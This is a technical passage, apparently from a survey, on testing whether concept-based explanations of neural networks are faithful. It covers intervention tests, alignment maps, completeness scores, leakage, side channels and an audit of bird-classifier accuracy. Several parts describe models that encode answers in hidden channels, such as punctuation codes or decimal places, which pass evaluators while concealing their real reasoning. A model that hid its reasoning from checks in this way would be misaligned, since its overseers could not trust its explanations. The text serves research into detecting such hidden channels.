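Some models first select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues considered these models faithful by construction and did not give them deletion scores. But if the selector and classifier are trained together, the selector may compute the answer itself and encode it in its selection. Hsia and colleagues describe a selector that picks out a full stop for one answer and a comma for the other. The classifier does use the punctuation mark, but a reader can't learn from it why a review was classified as positive. A set of metrics called EVAL-X uses a separately trained evaluator to detect such codes, but Hsia and colleagues found two simple ones that still got the best possible scores.

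### Correcting a concept

Interventions on concepts avoid damaged images, because they change a value after the perception network has run. Koh and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models by replacing predicted concepts with their true values and measuring performance again. For a chosen set of concepts,

intervention gain = accuracy with the true values − accuracy with the predicted values

Suppose the car makes the right decision on 900 of 1,000 test images, and correcting the "red light" concept wherever it is wrong raises this to 950. This gain of 5 percentage points shows that the reasoner uses the concept and that the perception network often gets it wrong.

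A gain of zero is harder to interpret, because the reasoner may ignore the concept or the network may already predict it correctly. Or every image where the network missed a red light may have contained a pedestrian, so the car stopped anyway. Setting the concept to "yes" and then to "no" helps distinguish these cases. If the answer changes on images without a pedestrian, the reasoner does use the concept. If it never changes on those images, the answer may be reaching the output through a bypass.

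Corrections can also make a model worse. When the car that labels pedestrians as red lights sees a pedestrian at a green light, it reports a red light and no pedestrian. It stops, which is right, but for the wrong reason. Correcting only the red light leaves it no reason to stop, so it goes. Correcting the pedestrian as well makes it stop again. Similarly, a digit-addition model that swaps its two digits reads images of a 3 and a 5 as 5 and 3, and still gets the correct sum of 8. Correcting only the first digit gives 3 + 3 = 6. If accuracy falls after a single correction and recovers after several, the concepts may not match their names. Correcting every concept at once would hide the problem, because the reasoner would then get only true values.

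This test needs labels for the concepts, and its results can depend on how the evaluator encodes the correction. If a learned reasoner has only received values between 0.05 and 0.95, a corrected value of exactly 1 is outside that range, which may partly explain a change in its answer.

### Swapping values between inputs

Geiger and colleagues developed a more general test of whether a network follows a symbolic algorithm. It takes two inputs, called the base and the source. In an *interchange intervention*, the evaluator runs the network on the base but replaces some of its internal activations with those it produces when run on the source. The evaluator then makes the matching swap in the algorithm and compares the network's answer with the algorithm's.

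Suppose a network adds three digits, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. The source's intermediate sum is 9, and using it in the base calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. If certain activations in the network hold the intermediate sum, copying them from the source run into the base run should also make the network answer 12. If the network still answers 6, copying those activations had no effect on the answer. If it answers 15, copying them replaced the whole calculation, not just the intermediate sum.

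*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of trials in which the two answers match:

accuracy = (swaps after which network and algorithm agree) / (all swaps tested)

This test is simple to run on the displayed part of a hybrid model because each concept has a known location. Suppose the car has a bypass that tracks brake lights. The base image shows a red light and a braking lorry, and the source image shows a green light and an empty road. According to the car's rule, copying "red light: no" from the source should make the car go. If it still stops, something other than the displayed concepts is affecting the answer.

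It is harder to know what to swap inside a neural network, because a quantity such as the intermediate sum may be spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues search for an *alignment map*, a reversible function φ that turns the activations into new coordinates, some of which may represent only that quantity. The evaluator swaps those coordinates and applies the reverse function to convert the result back into activations. Gradient descent adjusts φ to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible, and the final score is computed on pairs of inputs that the search did not use. In the original method, φ could only rotate the activations.

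### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is uninformative if φ can be any reversible function, because any algorithm for a task can then match any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are, and that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and can produce every output. It also assumes that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the steps of the algorithm.

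An unrestricted φ can make a network seem to follow an algorithm even though φ supplied the connection. Roughly, this is possible because a swap creates a mixture of base and source that normally never occurs in the network, so φ can link each mixture to whichever activations produce the answer the algorithm requires.

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn from examples, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names, then picks one. With a flexible neural network as φ, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for untrained models with random weights.

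In another experiment, however, on a task about whether pairs of numbers are equal, one proposed algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their most flexible map was still too small for that algorithm.

Simple maps were more informative. A linear map of the kind Geiger and colleagues used came close to a perfect match only after full training in the largest model tested, which had 410 million parameters. But restricting φ to linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts are stored differently. A simple map can therefore miss an algorithm that the network follows, and allowing flexible maps can produce a match to an algorithm that the network does not follow.

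Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. This neuron has no connection to the output, so the model does not use gender to choose the verb.

A swap can make gender appear to affect the verb even when it doesn't. Suppose the gender neuron is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and a second neuron makes the model write "is" when negative and "are" when positive. The two neurons have values (−3, −1) for "the man next to the counter" and (3, −1) for "the woman next to the counter", so the model writes "is" for both. Suppose also that one coordinate of φ is diagonal, depending equally on both neurons. Swapping that coordinate from "woman" into "man" adds 3 to both values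 and gives (0, 2). The second neuron is now positive, so the model writes "are". The test appears to show that a female subject causes a plural verb, but this effect comes only from the diagonal coordinate, which mixes the two neurons.

In trained language models, the same search found false features of this kind for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. *Parasite Features* concludes that a match under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the network. A useful control is to run the same search for an algorithm that the network should not follow, such as choosing the verb by gender. If that algorithm scores as well as the proposed one, the score is not evidence for either.

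## Completeness of a set of concepts

Even if every concept an explanation names affects the answer, the explanation may omit others that matter just as much. Completeness concerns these omissions, which deletion and intervention tests don't check because they test only the named concepts. Besides its meaning for rules, the term has separate meanings for importance scores, sets of concepts, and models in which one network has to convince another.

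### Importance scores that add up

A list of importance scores is complete if the scores add up to the change in output that they explain. With φᵢ for the score of feature i, this *summation axiom* is

Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(baseline)

where the baseline is a reference input, such as an empty road. When the stopping car sees both a red light and a pedestrian, its output for "stop" is 1, against 0 for the empty road, so the scores must add up to 1. The two Shapley values of 1/2 do. But giving all the credit to the green light would also satisfy the axiom. The axiom ensures that the scores account for the whole output, but not that the credit goes to the right features.

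### Recovering the answer from the concepts

A set of concepts is complete if the concept values alone are enough to get the answers right as often as the model does. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a score. They cut a trained network f in two. The lower part turns the input into a list of numbers, its activations, and the upper part h turns the activations into an answer. Each concept is a direction in the space of activations, and its value measures how strongly an input's activations point that way, with small values set to zero. A new function g then translates the concept values back into activations, and h computes an answer from them. The concept completeness score is

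η = (best accuracy of h(g(concept values)) − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of f − chance accuracy)

where "best" means the highest accuracy that any choice of g can achieve.

Take a model that identifies 200 bird species, so that guessing is right 0.5% of the time. If the model is right on 80% of photographs and the best g reaches 60%, then

η = (60 − 0.5) / (80 − 0.5) = 59.5 / 79.5 ≈ 0.75

The concepts recover about three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. Completeness differs from fidelity because it compares the accuracies of the model and the concepts rather than their individual answers. The photographs that both classify correctly could make up as little as 40% of the total, and the score would still be 0.75.

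The choice of chance accuracy matters when one answer is more common than the other. Suppose the car sees a red light in 30% of images, a pedestrian but no red light in 10%, and neither in 60%. From the red light alone, the best guess is "stop" when it is present and "go" when it is absent, which matches the car in 90% of images. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a formula for this figure that avoids fitting g, for a single yes-or-no concept and a model with two answers. With "stop" as +1 and "go" as −1, it is

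1/2 + 1/2 × Σ |average answer for this concept value| × (share of inputs with this value)

or 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 × 0.3 + 5/7 × 0.7) = 0.9. Taking chance as 50%, completeness is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. However, an irrelevant concept, such as whether the car's radio is on, would also get a positive score. Always guessing "go" matches the car 60% of the time, which gives (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2. Using 60% as the chance level would bring the irrelevant concept down to 0 and the red light to 0.75.

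Yeh and colleagues also developed a method that searches for complete sets of concepts. For a network that classified film reviews with 90% accuracy, it found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97, which means that predictions based on them were correct for about 89% of reviews. The concepts had no names, so the researchers read the phrases closest to each one and judged two concepts to be mostly negative and two mostly positive. They then added such phrases to the end of test reviews. The network's average score, originally 0.516, fell to 0.103 and 0.364 with phrases from the two negative concepts, and rose to 0.594 and 0.678 with phrases from the positive ones. Because this test was an intervention, it gave better evidence than the completeness score that the concepts influenced the network.

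Yeh and colleagues divided the credit among the concepts using Shapley values, which must add up to the completeness of the whole set. The four published values are 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. They add up to 0.90, but the completeness of the set is 0.97. The two figures should match if all the numbers come from the same run.

### The function fitted on top

A more flexible g can raise the completeness score without any change to the concepts or the model. Suppose a model always correctly decides whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The concepts are "the first digit is odd" and "the second digit is odd", and each is true half the time. The sum is odd when exactly one of them is true. If g and the upper part of the network are both linear, so that they can only add up weighted concepts, they can get at most three of the four combinations right. The best accuracy is then 75%,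 which gives a completeness of (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If a small neural network replaces the linear g, it can get all four right, and completeness rises to 1.

Either concept alone has a completeness of 0, because knowing whether one digit is odd does not help predict whether the sum is odd. Yeh and colleagues used a general version of this example to show why one has to score concepts as a set.

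In their experiments, g was a neural network with 500 hidden units. They kept the model's own upper part instead of training a new one, partly so that the score would depend on the model under study. g can still combine the concepts in ways the model never does. A completeness of 1 therefore shows that some function can get the right answers from these concepts, but not that the displayed rules do. For a hybrid model, one can also measure accuracy using the model's own reasoner instead of a fitted function.

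### A prover and a verifier

The third meaning comes from *prover–verifier* models, in which one network selects evidence and another has to decide from that evidence alone. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, apply the idea to concepts. A pretrained network turns an image into concept values. A prover selects a few of them, 12 for pictures of simple solids and 32 for photographs, and a verifier sees only those values. During training, a second prover selects concepts that might mislead the verifier, which may answer "don't know". The two scores are

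completeness = share of inputs on which the verifier is right, given the helpful prover's selection

soundness = share of inputs on which the verifier is right or abstains, given the misleading prover's selection

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, completeness was 83.3% and soundness was 99.99%. On the larger ImageNet collection, they were 67.0% and 99.9%, while an ordinary image network had an accuracy of 76.0%. High soundness means little on its own, because a verifier that always abstains would score 100%. An earlier prover–verifier model that selects pixels had a soundness of 96.3% on CIFAR-100 but a completeness of only 15.3%.

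The misleading prover is meant to prevent secret codes, such as the punctuation marks described earlier. If the verifier treated a comma as a sign of a negative review, the misleading prover could select a comma from a positive review and cause the verifier to misclassify it. High soundness therefore makes such codes less likely.

Under some assumptions, the two scores also guarantee that the selected concepts are informative. Let precision be the average chance that another input with the same selected concept values belongs to the same class. For two equally common classes,

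precision ≥ 1 − e_c − r · e_s / (1 − e_c + r · e_s), with r = κ/α

Here e_c is the error rate with the helpful prover, and e_s is the rate at which the misleading prover gets the verifier to give a wrong answer, each for the worse of the two classes. κ is large if uninformative concepts can be concentrated in a few inputs of one class and spread over many of the other. α compares the misleading prover's success with the helpful prover's. With e_c = 5%, e_s = 1% and both κ and α equal to 1, precision is at least 94%. If κ is 12, its highest possible value when the prover selects 12 concepts, the guaranteed precision drops to 84%. If the misleading prover is also only a tenth as successful as the helpful one (α = 0.1), the guaranteed precision drops to 39%.

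Turan and colleagues acknowledge that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data. They treat the theory as motivation for their scores and state that it is not a causal guarantee. The theory also does not cover the names of the concepts, which come from the pretrained network. Both scores could therefore be excellent even if the concept named "red light" actually tracked pedestrians.

### Concepts with no meaning

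Even concepts chosen at random can be complete. Take a toy network with two activations, a₁ and a₂, that bases its answer on a₁ + a₂. Someone draws random weights and gives the results the names of bird features:

"yellow belly" = a₁ + 2a₂

"black crown" = 3a₁ − a₂

These values are unrelated to yellow bellies or black crowns. But a classifier fitted on top of them can compute (4 × "yellow belly" + "black crown") / 7, which equals a₁ + a₂, so it always gives the same answer as the network. According to the explanation, the yellow belly would have four times the weight of the black crown.

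Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version. A network has d activations, and a linear classifier with weights w computes a score from them. A second linear classifier tries to reproduce that score from k random concepts. Its expected squared error is at most

λ · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

where λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. With 512 activations, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 reduce the error to zero.

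Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that far fewer random concepts may be enough:

1. A network's activations lie close to a surface with many fewer dimensions than there are activations, much as a sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room.
2. Enough random projections almost certainly keep the distances between points on this surface nearly unchanged. The number required grows in proportion to the surface's dimension m, but only with the logarithm of d. Sharply curved surfaces need more.
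3. Because the distances survive, a sufficiently flexible classifier can work out the original activations from the random concept values.
4. The classifier can then do with those activations whatever the original network did.

For example, if the toy network had a third activation that always equalled a₁ − a₂, two random concepts would still be enough, because the three activations would span only two dimensions.

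The first step is a hypothesis that Schmalwasser and colleagues support with cited evidence, though they accept that it may fail in some settings. The third step shows that a suitable classifier exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. They write the classifier out for one special case, where the activations fill a flat m-dimensional space and the network's last step is linear. In that case, m random concepts rebuild every activation exactly, with probability 1.

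The experiments covered bird photographs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a synthetic dataset. As the number of random concepts grew, accuracy approached that of the network without a concept layer. Models with named concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random ones.

Srivastava and colleagues tried to separate meaningful concepts from random ones by limiting how many each class may use. Their *number of effective concepts* is the average number of concepts per class that have a non-zero weight. The table shows accuracy when this number is five. LF-CBM is an earlier method that takes its concept labels from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. VLG-CBM, the method from Srivastava and colleagues, uses an object detector instead.

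| Images and underlying network | Random concepts | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ordinary image network | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, ordinary image network | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

The limit helped in most cases, but in the last row random concepts beat LF-CBM by 15 points. The limit may have had so little effect there because the classifier had 512 random values available and could use a different five for each species.

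Limiting the number of concepts during training is also safer than displaying only the five most important ones. When Srivastava and colleagues removed all but the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of LF-CBM's answers changed, as did 81% and 98% of the answers from two other methods. Only 0.12% changed for VLG-CBM, which was trained with the limit. The top five concepts would therefore have been a very incomplete explanation of the other three models.

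### Checking the concepts directly

Since accuracy reveals so little about the concepts, Schmalwasser and colleagues propose testing them directly. They study post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which add a concept layer to a trained network. Task images rarely come with concept labels, so developers either learn the concepts from a different, labelled collection or have another AI model label the task images.

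The researchers compared these approaches on the synthetic dataset, whose images show objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They measured how often each set of concepts was correct, then computed the final answer both with a classifier fitted to the predicted concepts and with the correct rule for deriving the answer from true concepts. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

| How the concepts were learned | Concepts correct | Fitted classifier | Correct rule |
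|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images of several objects that all share the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Images in which at least one object has the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images labelled by CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images labelled by DINOv3, another image model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
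| Task images labelled by Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The fitted classifier was nearly perfect in every row, so a completeness score based on it would always be close to 1. The correct rule's accuracy ranged from 100% down to 4%.

To detect a mismatch between the images used to learn the concepts and the task images, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two collections apart by their activations. If its error rate is ε, the estimated divergence is

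d ≈ 2 × (1 − 2ε)

A classifier that can only guess has an error rate of 50%, which gives a divergence of 0, while an error rate of 10% gives 1.6. In theory, the error of the concepts on the task images is at most their error on the training images plus half the divergence, plus some smaller terms. This bound is very loose, since a divergence of 1.6 allows for 80 percentage points of extra error. The divergence still worked well for ranking collections. Its correlation with the actual change in concept error was above 0.9 on the synthetic images and above 0.85 in a test with bird photographs and Broden, a general collection of labelled concepts. Measuring it requires no concept labels for the task images. However, the method relies on a concept meaning the same thing in both collections, and the divergence may also reflect differences that do not affect the concept, such as lighting.

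Systematic errors in machine-made labels matter more than random ones. If a labeller gets "boat" wrong at random, the mistakes largely cancel out during training, which is why random errors in a quarter of the labels did little harm. If it applies that label to every image containing water, the network learns to identify water as a boat. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore measured the size of the labelling errors and their correlation with the network's activations. They found significant correlations for all three labelling models, on synthetic images and bird images, but not for random errors.

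This second metric is less convincing as a way to choose a labeller. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Grounding DINO ranks best by this metric. Yet its concepts gave by far the worst result with the correct rule. The researchers noticed that it often failed to detect concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from any given image, so a labeller that usually outputs "absent" can be right 85% of the time and still be useless for identifying the object. The metric also requires true concept labels, which developers who rely on machine-made labels usually don't have.

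### What a high or low score supports

A high completeness score is evidence that the concept values contain most of the information needed for the answer. Scoring the same number of random directions with the same kind of g helps show how much of the score is due to the choice of concepts. If random directions reached 55% in the bird example, their completeness would be 0.69, and the 0.75 for the named concepts would be much less impressive.

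A concept bottleneck model without a bypass automatically gets a high completeness score, because a sufficiently flexible g can match the model's accuracy whatever the concepts mean. The score is more informative if g receives the true concept labels, because it then measures whether the named concepts, in their ordinary sense, are enough for the task. If the model is more accurate than the true concepts allow, it may be using information that those concepts do not contain, which leakage measures are designed to detect.

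A low score can support a stronger conclusion, provided g is flexible enough and has enough training data. If no function of the bird concepts is right on more than 60% of photographs, no rule set based on them can be either. The model is right on 80%, so any such rules must disagree with it on at least 20% of photographs, which limits their fidelity to 80%. If g is too weak, the low score may result only from the limits of g, as in the odd-sum example, where a linear g scored 0.5 on a set of concepts that determined every answer.

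## Leakage: decisions that use more than the concepts say

A model that is more accurate than its true concepts allow may be getting the extra information through leakage within the concept values or through a bypass around them. Either way, the displayed concepts only partly explain the answer.

### What a decimal place can carry

Suppose two bird species both have red wings, and a perception network scores "has a red wing" at 0.70 for every bird of the first species and 0.71 for every bird of the second. Both scores correctly round to "yes", and most readers would treat them as the same. But a classifier that subtracts 0.705 and multiplies the result by 1,000 gets −5 for one species and +5 for the other, so it can tell them apart every time. The explanation would then attribute the distinction to wing colour, even though both species have red wings.

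Joint training, in which a concept bottleneck model learns its concepts and its answers together, encourages such codes. It minimises

λ × concept error + answer error

where λ sets how much the concepts count. With the usual logarithmic error, a score of 0.70 for a concept that is present costs 0.36, and a score of 0.71 costs 0.34. The code therefore has almost no effect on the concept error, but it can greatly reduce the answer error.

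*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) demonstrated leakage on a toy task whose answer is "yes" if either of two concepts is present. With λ = 1, the scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and with the answer. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of these scores looked more like the answer's than the first concept's.

In their medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records, so the model may learn to store signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then overwrite those signs too, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

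### Embeddings and side channels

A *concept embedding model* gives extra information much more room. For each concept, the network outputs a score p and two lists of numbers, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent". The classifier receives the mixture

p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻

but the user sees only p. The network computes new lists for every image, so two birds with the same score can send different numbers to the classifier. Suppose both score 0.9 for "red wing" and v⁻ is (0, 0) for both. If v⁺ is (2, 1) for one bird and (2, 5) for the other, the classifier receives (1.8, 0.9) and (1.8, 4.5).

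Other models openly add a side channel, which is an input to the classifier that has no named meaning. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, by Debot and Marra, separates whether people can read the function that computes the answer from whether they can read its inputs. People can read a weighted sum, but it does not explain the answer if one of its inputs is an unnamed number that already encodes that answer.

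Leakage can also occur in models that use logical rules. One model that Debot and Marra describe learns a set of rules, and its side channel picks which rule to apply to each input. The user can read the chosen rule but not the reason for choosing it. If the set contained "always stop" and "never stop", the side channel could determine every decision without using the concepts.

### Measuring leaked information

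The two main leakage scores use *mutual information*, written I(a; b), which is how many bits knowing a tells you about b on average. The entropy H(b) is the number of bits needed to know b completely. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write out the scores that Parisini and colleagues proposed. With cᵢ for a true concept, ĉᵢ for its predicted value and y for the answer, *concept-task leakage* is

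CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

and *inter-concept leakage* is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ) · H(ĉⱼ)))

One measure of leakage is how much more information a predicted concept gives about the answer than the true concept does. Another is how much more information two predicted concepts give about each other than the true concepts do.

Take the car that stops for a red light or a pedestrian, and suppose each is present half the time, independently of the other. The car stops in three quarters of cases, so H(y) is 0.81 bits. The true red-light concept provides 0.31 of them. Now suppose the network reports pedestrians perfectly but scores the red light as follows:

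| Scene | Share of images | Red-light score | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, with or without a pedestrian | 50% | 0.9 | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | 25% | 0.2 | Stop |
| Neither | 25% | 0.1 | Go |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the red-light score alone now determines the answer, so it provides all 0.81 bits. CTL for the red light is (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81 ≈ 0.62. In the half of the images without a red light, the score also reveals whether there is a pedestrian. The two predicted concepts therefore share 0.5 bits, whereas the true concepts share none. The predicted concepts have entropies of 1.5 bits and 1 bit, so ICL is 0.5 / √1.5 ≈ 0.41.

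A simpler measure, used in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, is the surplus accuracy:

surplus = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

If the car's only concept were the red light, the best rule based on its true value would be right 75% of the time. The leaky score allows 100%, so the surplus is 25 percentage points. With both concepts in the model, the true values already allow 100% and the surplus is 0, even though the red-light score has not changed. Surplus accuracy therefore detects leakage only when the leakage raises accuracy above what the concepts' true values allow. The paper makes an exception for models with a side channel, because these models can legitimately exceed the limit.

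The information-based scores also have limitations. A poor detector might lose 0.3 bits of what the true concept reveals about the answer and add 0.3 bits of leaked information, so CTL would be 0 despite the leak. CTL is also computed one concept at a time, so it can miss leaked information that shows up only when two concept scores are read together. When concept scores are continuous, researchers have to estimate mutual information from samples.

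Even so, Parisini and colleagues found that the scores strongly predicted how models would respond to corrected concepts, better than earlier measures did. In a jointly trained model that classifies news articles with pictures, Moreau and colleagues found less concept-task leakage (CTL) in accurately predicted concepts than in poorly predicted ones, and the two kinds of leakage tended to rise together. They then added a version of CTL to the training error to reduce this leakage. After such training, a low CTL is weaker evidence on its own that little information leaks, because training may have moved the leaked information somewhere CTL does not measure.

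### Measuring reliance on a side channel

Leakage scores for concepts do not measure what passes through a side channel. Debot and Marra propose the *sidechannel independence score* (SIS), which compares a model's normal answers with its answers in "bottleneck mode". In this mode, the side channel no longer depends on the current image. The classifier uses the values that the side channel takes across the training data and averages the resulting predictions. Then

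SIS = (test inputs with the same answer in both modes) / (all test inputs)

Suppose the car has a side channel that tracks brake lights. It stops on 400 of 1,000 test images, but 120 of those stops would change to "go" in bottleneck mode. If its other decisions are the same in both modes, SIS is 88%. If the test images are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, puts the true score within about 4.3 points of this figure with 95% confidence. This average hides the fact that the side channel was responsible for 30% of the stops. Like other forms of fidelity, SIS is more informative when reported separately for each answer.

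A low SIS can occur even when no concepts are missing. In the earlier odd-sum example, the two concepts determine the answer, but a linear classifier can get only three of the four combinations right. A model that uses this classifier and is always right must rely on a side channel for the fourth, so its SIS cannot exceed 75%. Choosing a readable but weak reasoner can therefore make a model rely more on inputs that people cannot interpret.

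*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* reports that existing models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, and that penalising the difference between the two modes during training substantially reduced this reliance. A high SIS does not guarantee faithful explanations, because it assumes that the concept values themselves do not leak information. A model with no side channel gets an SIS of 100% even if every concept score encodes extra information.

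### Where a bird classifier's accuracy comes from

The most detailed check of both problems is *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, by Saralajew, Poeta and colleagues. CUB, the source of the bird photographs described earlier, contains 11,788 images and is the standard test for concept bottleneck models. For each photograph, one online worker recorded which attributes the bird showed. Koh and colleagues later replaced these records with a majority vote for each species, so all photographs of a species have the same 112 concept labels, even when a bird's legs are hidden or the females look different from the males.

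The species labels and the per-photograph labels agree on about 82% of photograph–concept pairs, or about 84% when only the labels that workers were most certain about are kept. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker recorded an attribute that is marked absent in the species label. A model whose outputs matched the workers' labels exactly would therefore score about 82% on the species labels, but both models in the audit scored about 95%. To score that high, a model has to infer attributes from signs of the species. It could score 100% by recognising the species and looking up its attributes.

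The next step was to measure how well the concepts alone predict the species. Given the true per-photograph concepts, the best of several classifiers identified 37.5% of birds correctly, whereas reported accuracies for published concept models are often above 70%. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as a reference point rather than a strict limit, because the workers made mistakes and yes-or-no labels cannot record shades of colour. Models trained on the same per-photograph labels are a fairer comparison, and they reached 58% and 68%, still 21 and 30 points above the reference.

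To find the source of the extra accuracy, the researchers fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to different parts of two trained models. The table shows how often each probe identified the species.

| Model and concept labels | Model itself | Probe on concept scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
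| Standard concept bottleneck, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| Concept embedding model, per-photograph labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Standard concept bottleneck, per-photograph labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

The difference between the first two columns is the *bypass gap*. The concept embedding model has a gap of 7 points with species labels and 15 with per-photograph labels, and its embeddings contain most or all of the missing information. The standard model has gaps of 4 points and 1 point, although its classifier is supposed to use only the concepts. Part of these gaps may come from fitting the probe after training, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence of a bypass.

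Rounding the scores is a common remedy for leakage, but with species labels it made almost no difference, because the pattern of yes and no across 112 concepts is enough to identify most species without the decimal places. Rounding mattered more with per-photograph labels, where it cut the probe's accuracy on the concept embedding model by 13 points.

A second experiment tested how species information gets into the scores. The researchers trained networks on species-level concept labels but not species names, and limited how much of the photograph could affect each feature.

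| Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of a probe on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Small patches brought the probe's accuracy close to the 37% reference, which suggests that most of the extra information came from parts of the picture outside the patch. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the first network also has a different design, and some of the drop may be due to the local networks recognising the concepts less well. Adding species names to the training of the 33-pixel network raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

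A concept's prediction can depend on a small patch of the image that is in the wrong place. When the network was trained on per-species labels, the strongest response for a head concept was near the head in 80% of cases, but the strongest response for a body concept was near the body in only 18%. The network often used the head, which differs most between species, to predict wing, tail and body concepts. Training on per-photograph labels raised the figure for body concepts to 46%.

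Finally, the researchers blurred the body part that each concept describes. In the concept embedding model, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. In the 33-pixel model, the score fell by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, so its scores did respond to the image.

The audit covered a single dataset with unusually awkward labels, so its percentages may not apply to other datasets. It also did not test what happens when users correct the concepts.

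### A leakage score near zero

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, measured leakage in four kinds of model that sort pictures of fictional robots into two types. The energy-based concept bottleneck model (ECBM) had almost none. Until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so the concepts it displays carry no extra information about the answer.

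In a more revealing test, the researchers "corrected" each model's concepts with its own predictions, rounded to yes or no. If a model reasons only from yes-or-no concepts, this should change nothing, so a fall in accuracy shows that it was using other information.

| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Change in accuracy with its own rounded concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
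| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

The standard model lost no accuracy, even though its concept-task leakage was about 30 times that of the ECBM. Its classifier did not use the extra information in its concept scores. The ECBM's predictions, however, relied on information from outside its concept scores. The leakage scores come from a single training run, but the ECBM's result follows from its design and is unlikely to be due to chance. The ECBM lost 44.5 points in the same test when another AI model had labelled the training concepts.

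One weakness of the test is that a model may also lose accuracy because the rounded values are unlike the values it was trained on. But the test takes little compute, needs no concept labels, and covers embeddings, side channels and the scores themselves.

### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate, and people will not want to use it. For example, a model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles.

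He therefore defines *benign leakage*. Split each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ, which changes when a user corrects the concept, and a remainder Rᵢ. Let X be the image, Y the answer and C the true concepts. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

- *Sufficiency*: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders hold everything that the image reveals about the answer beyond the true concepts.
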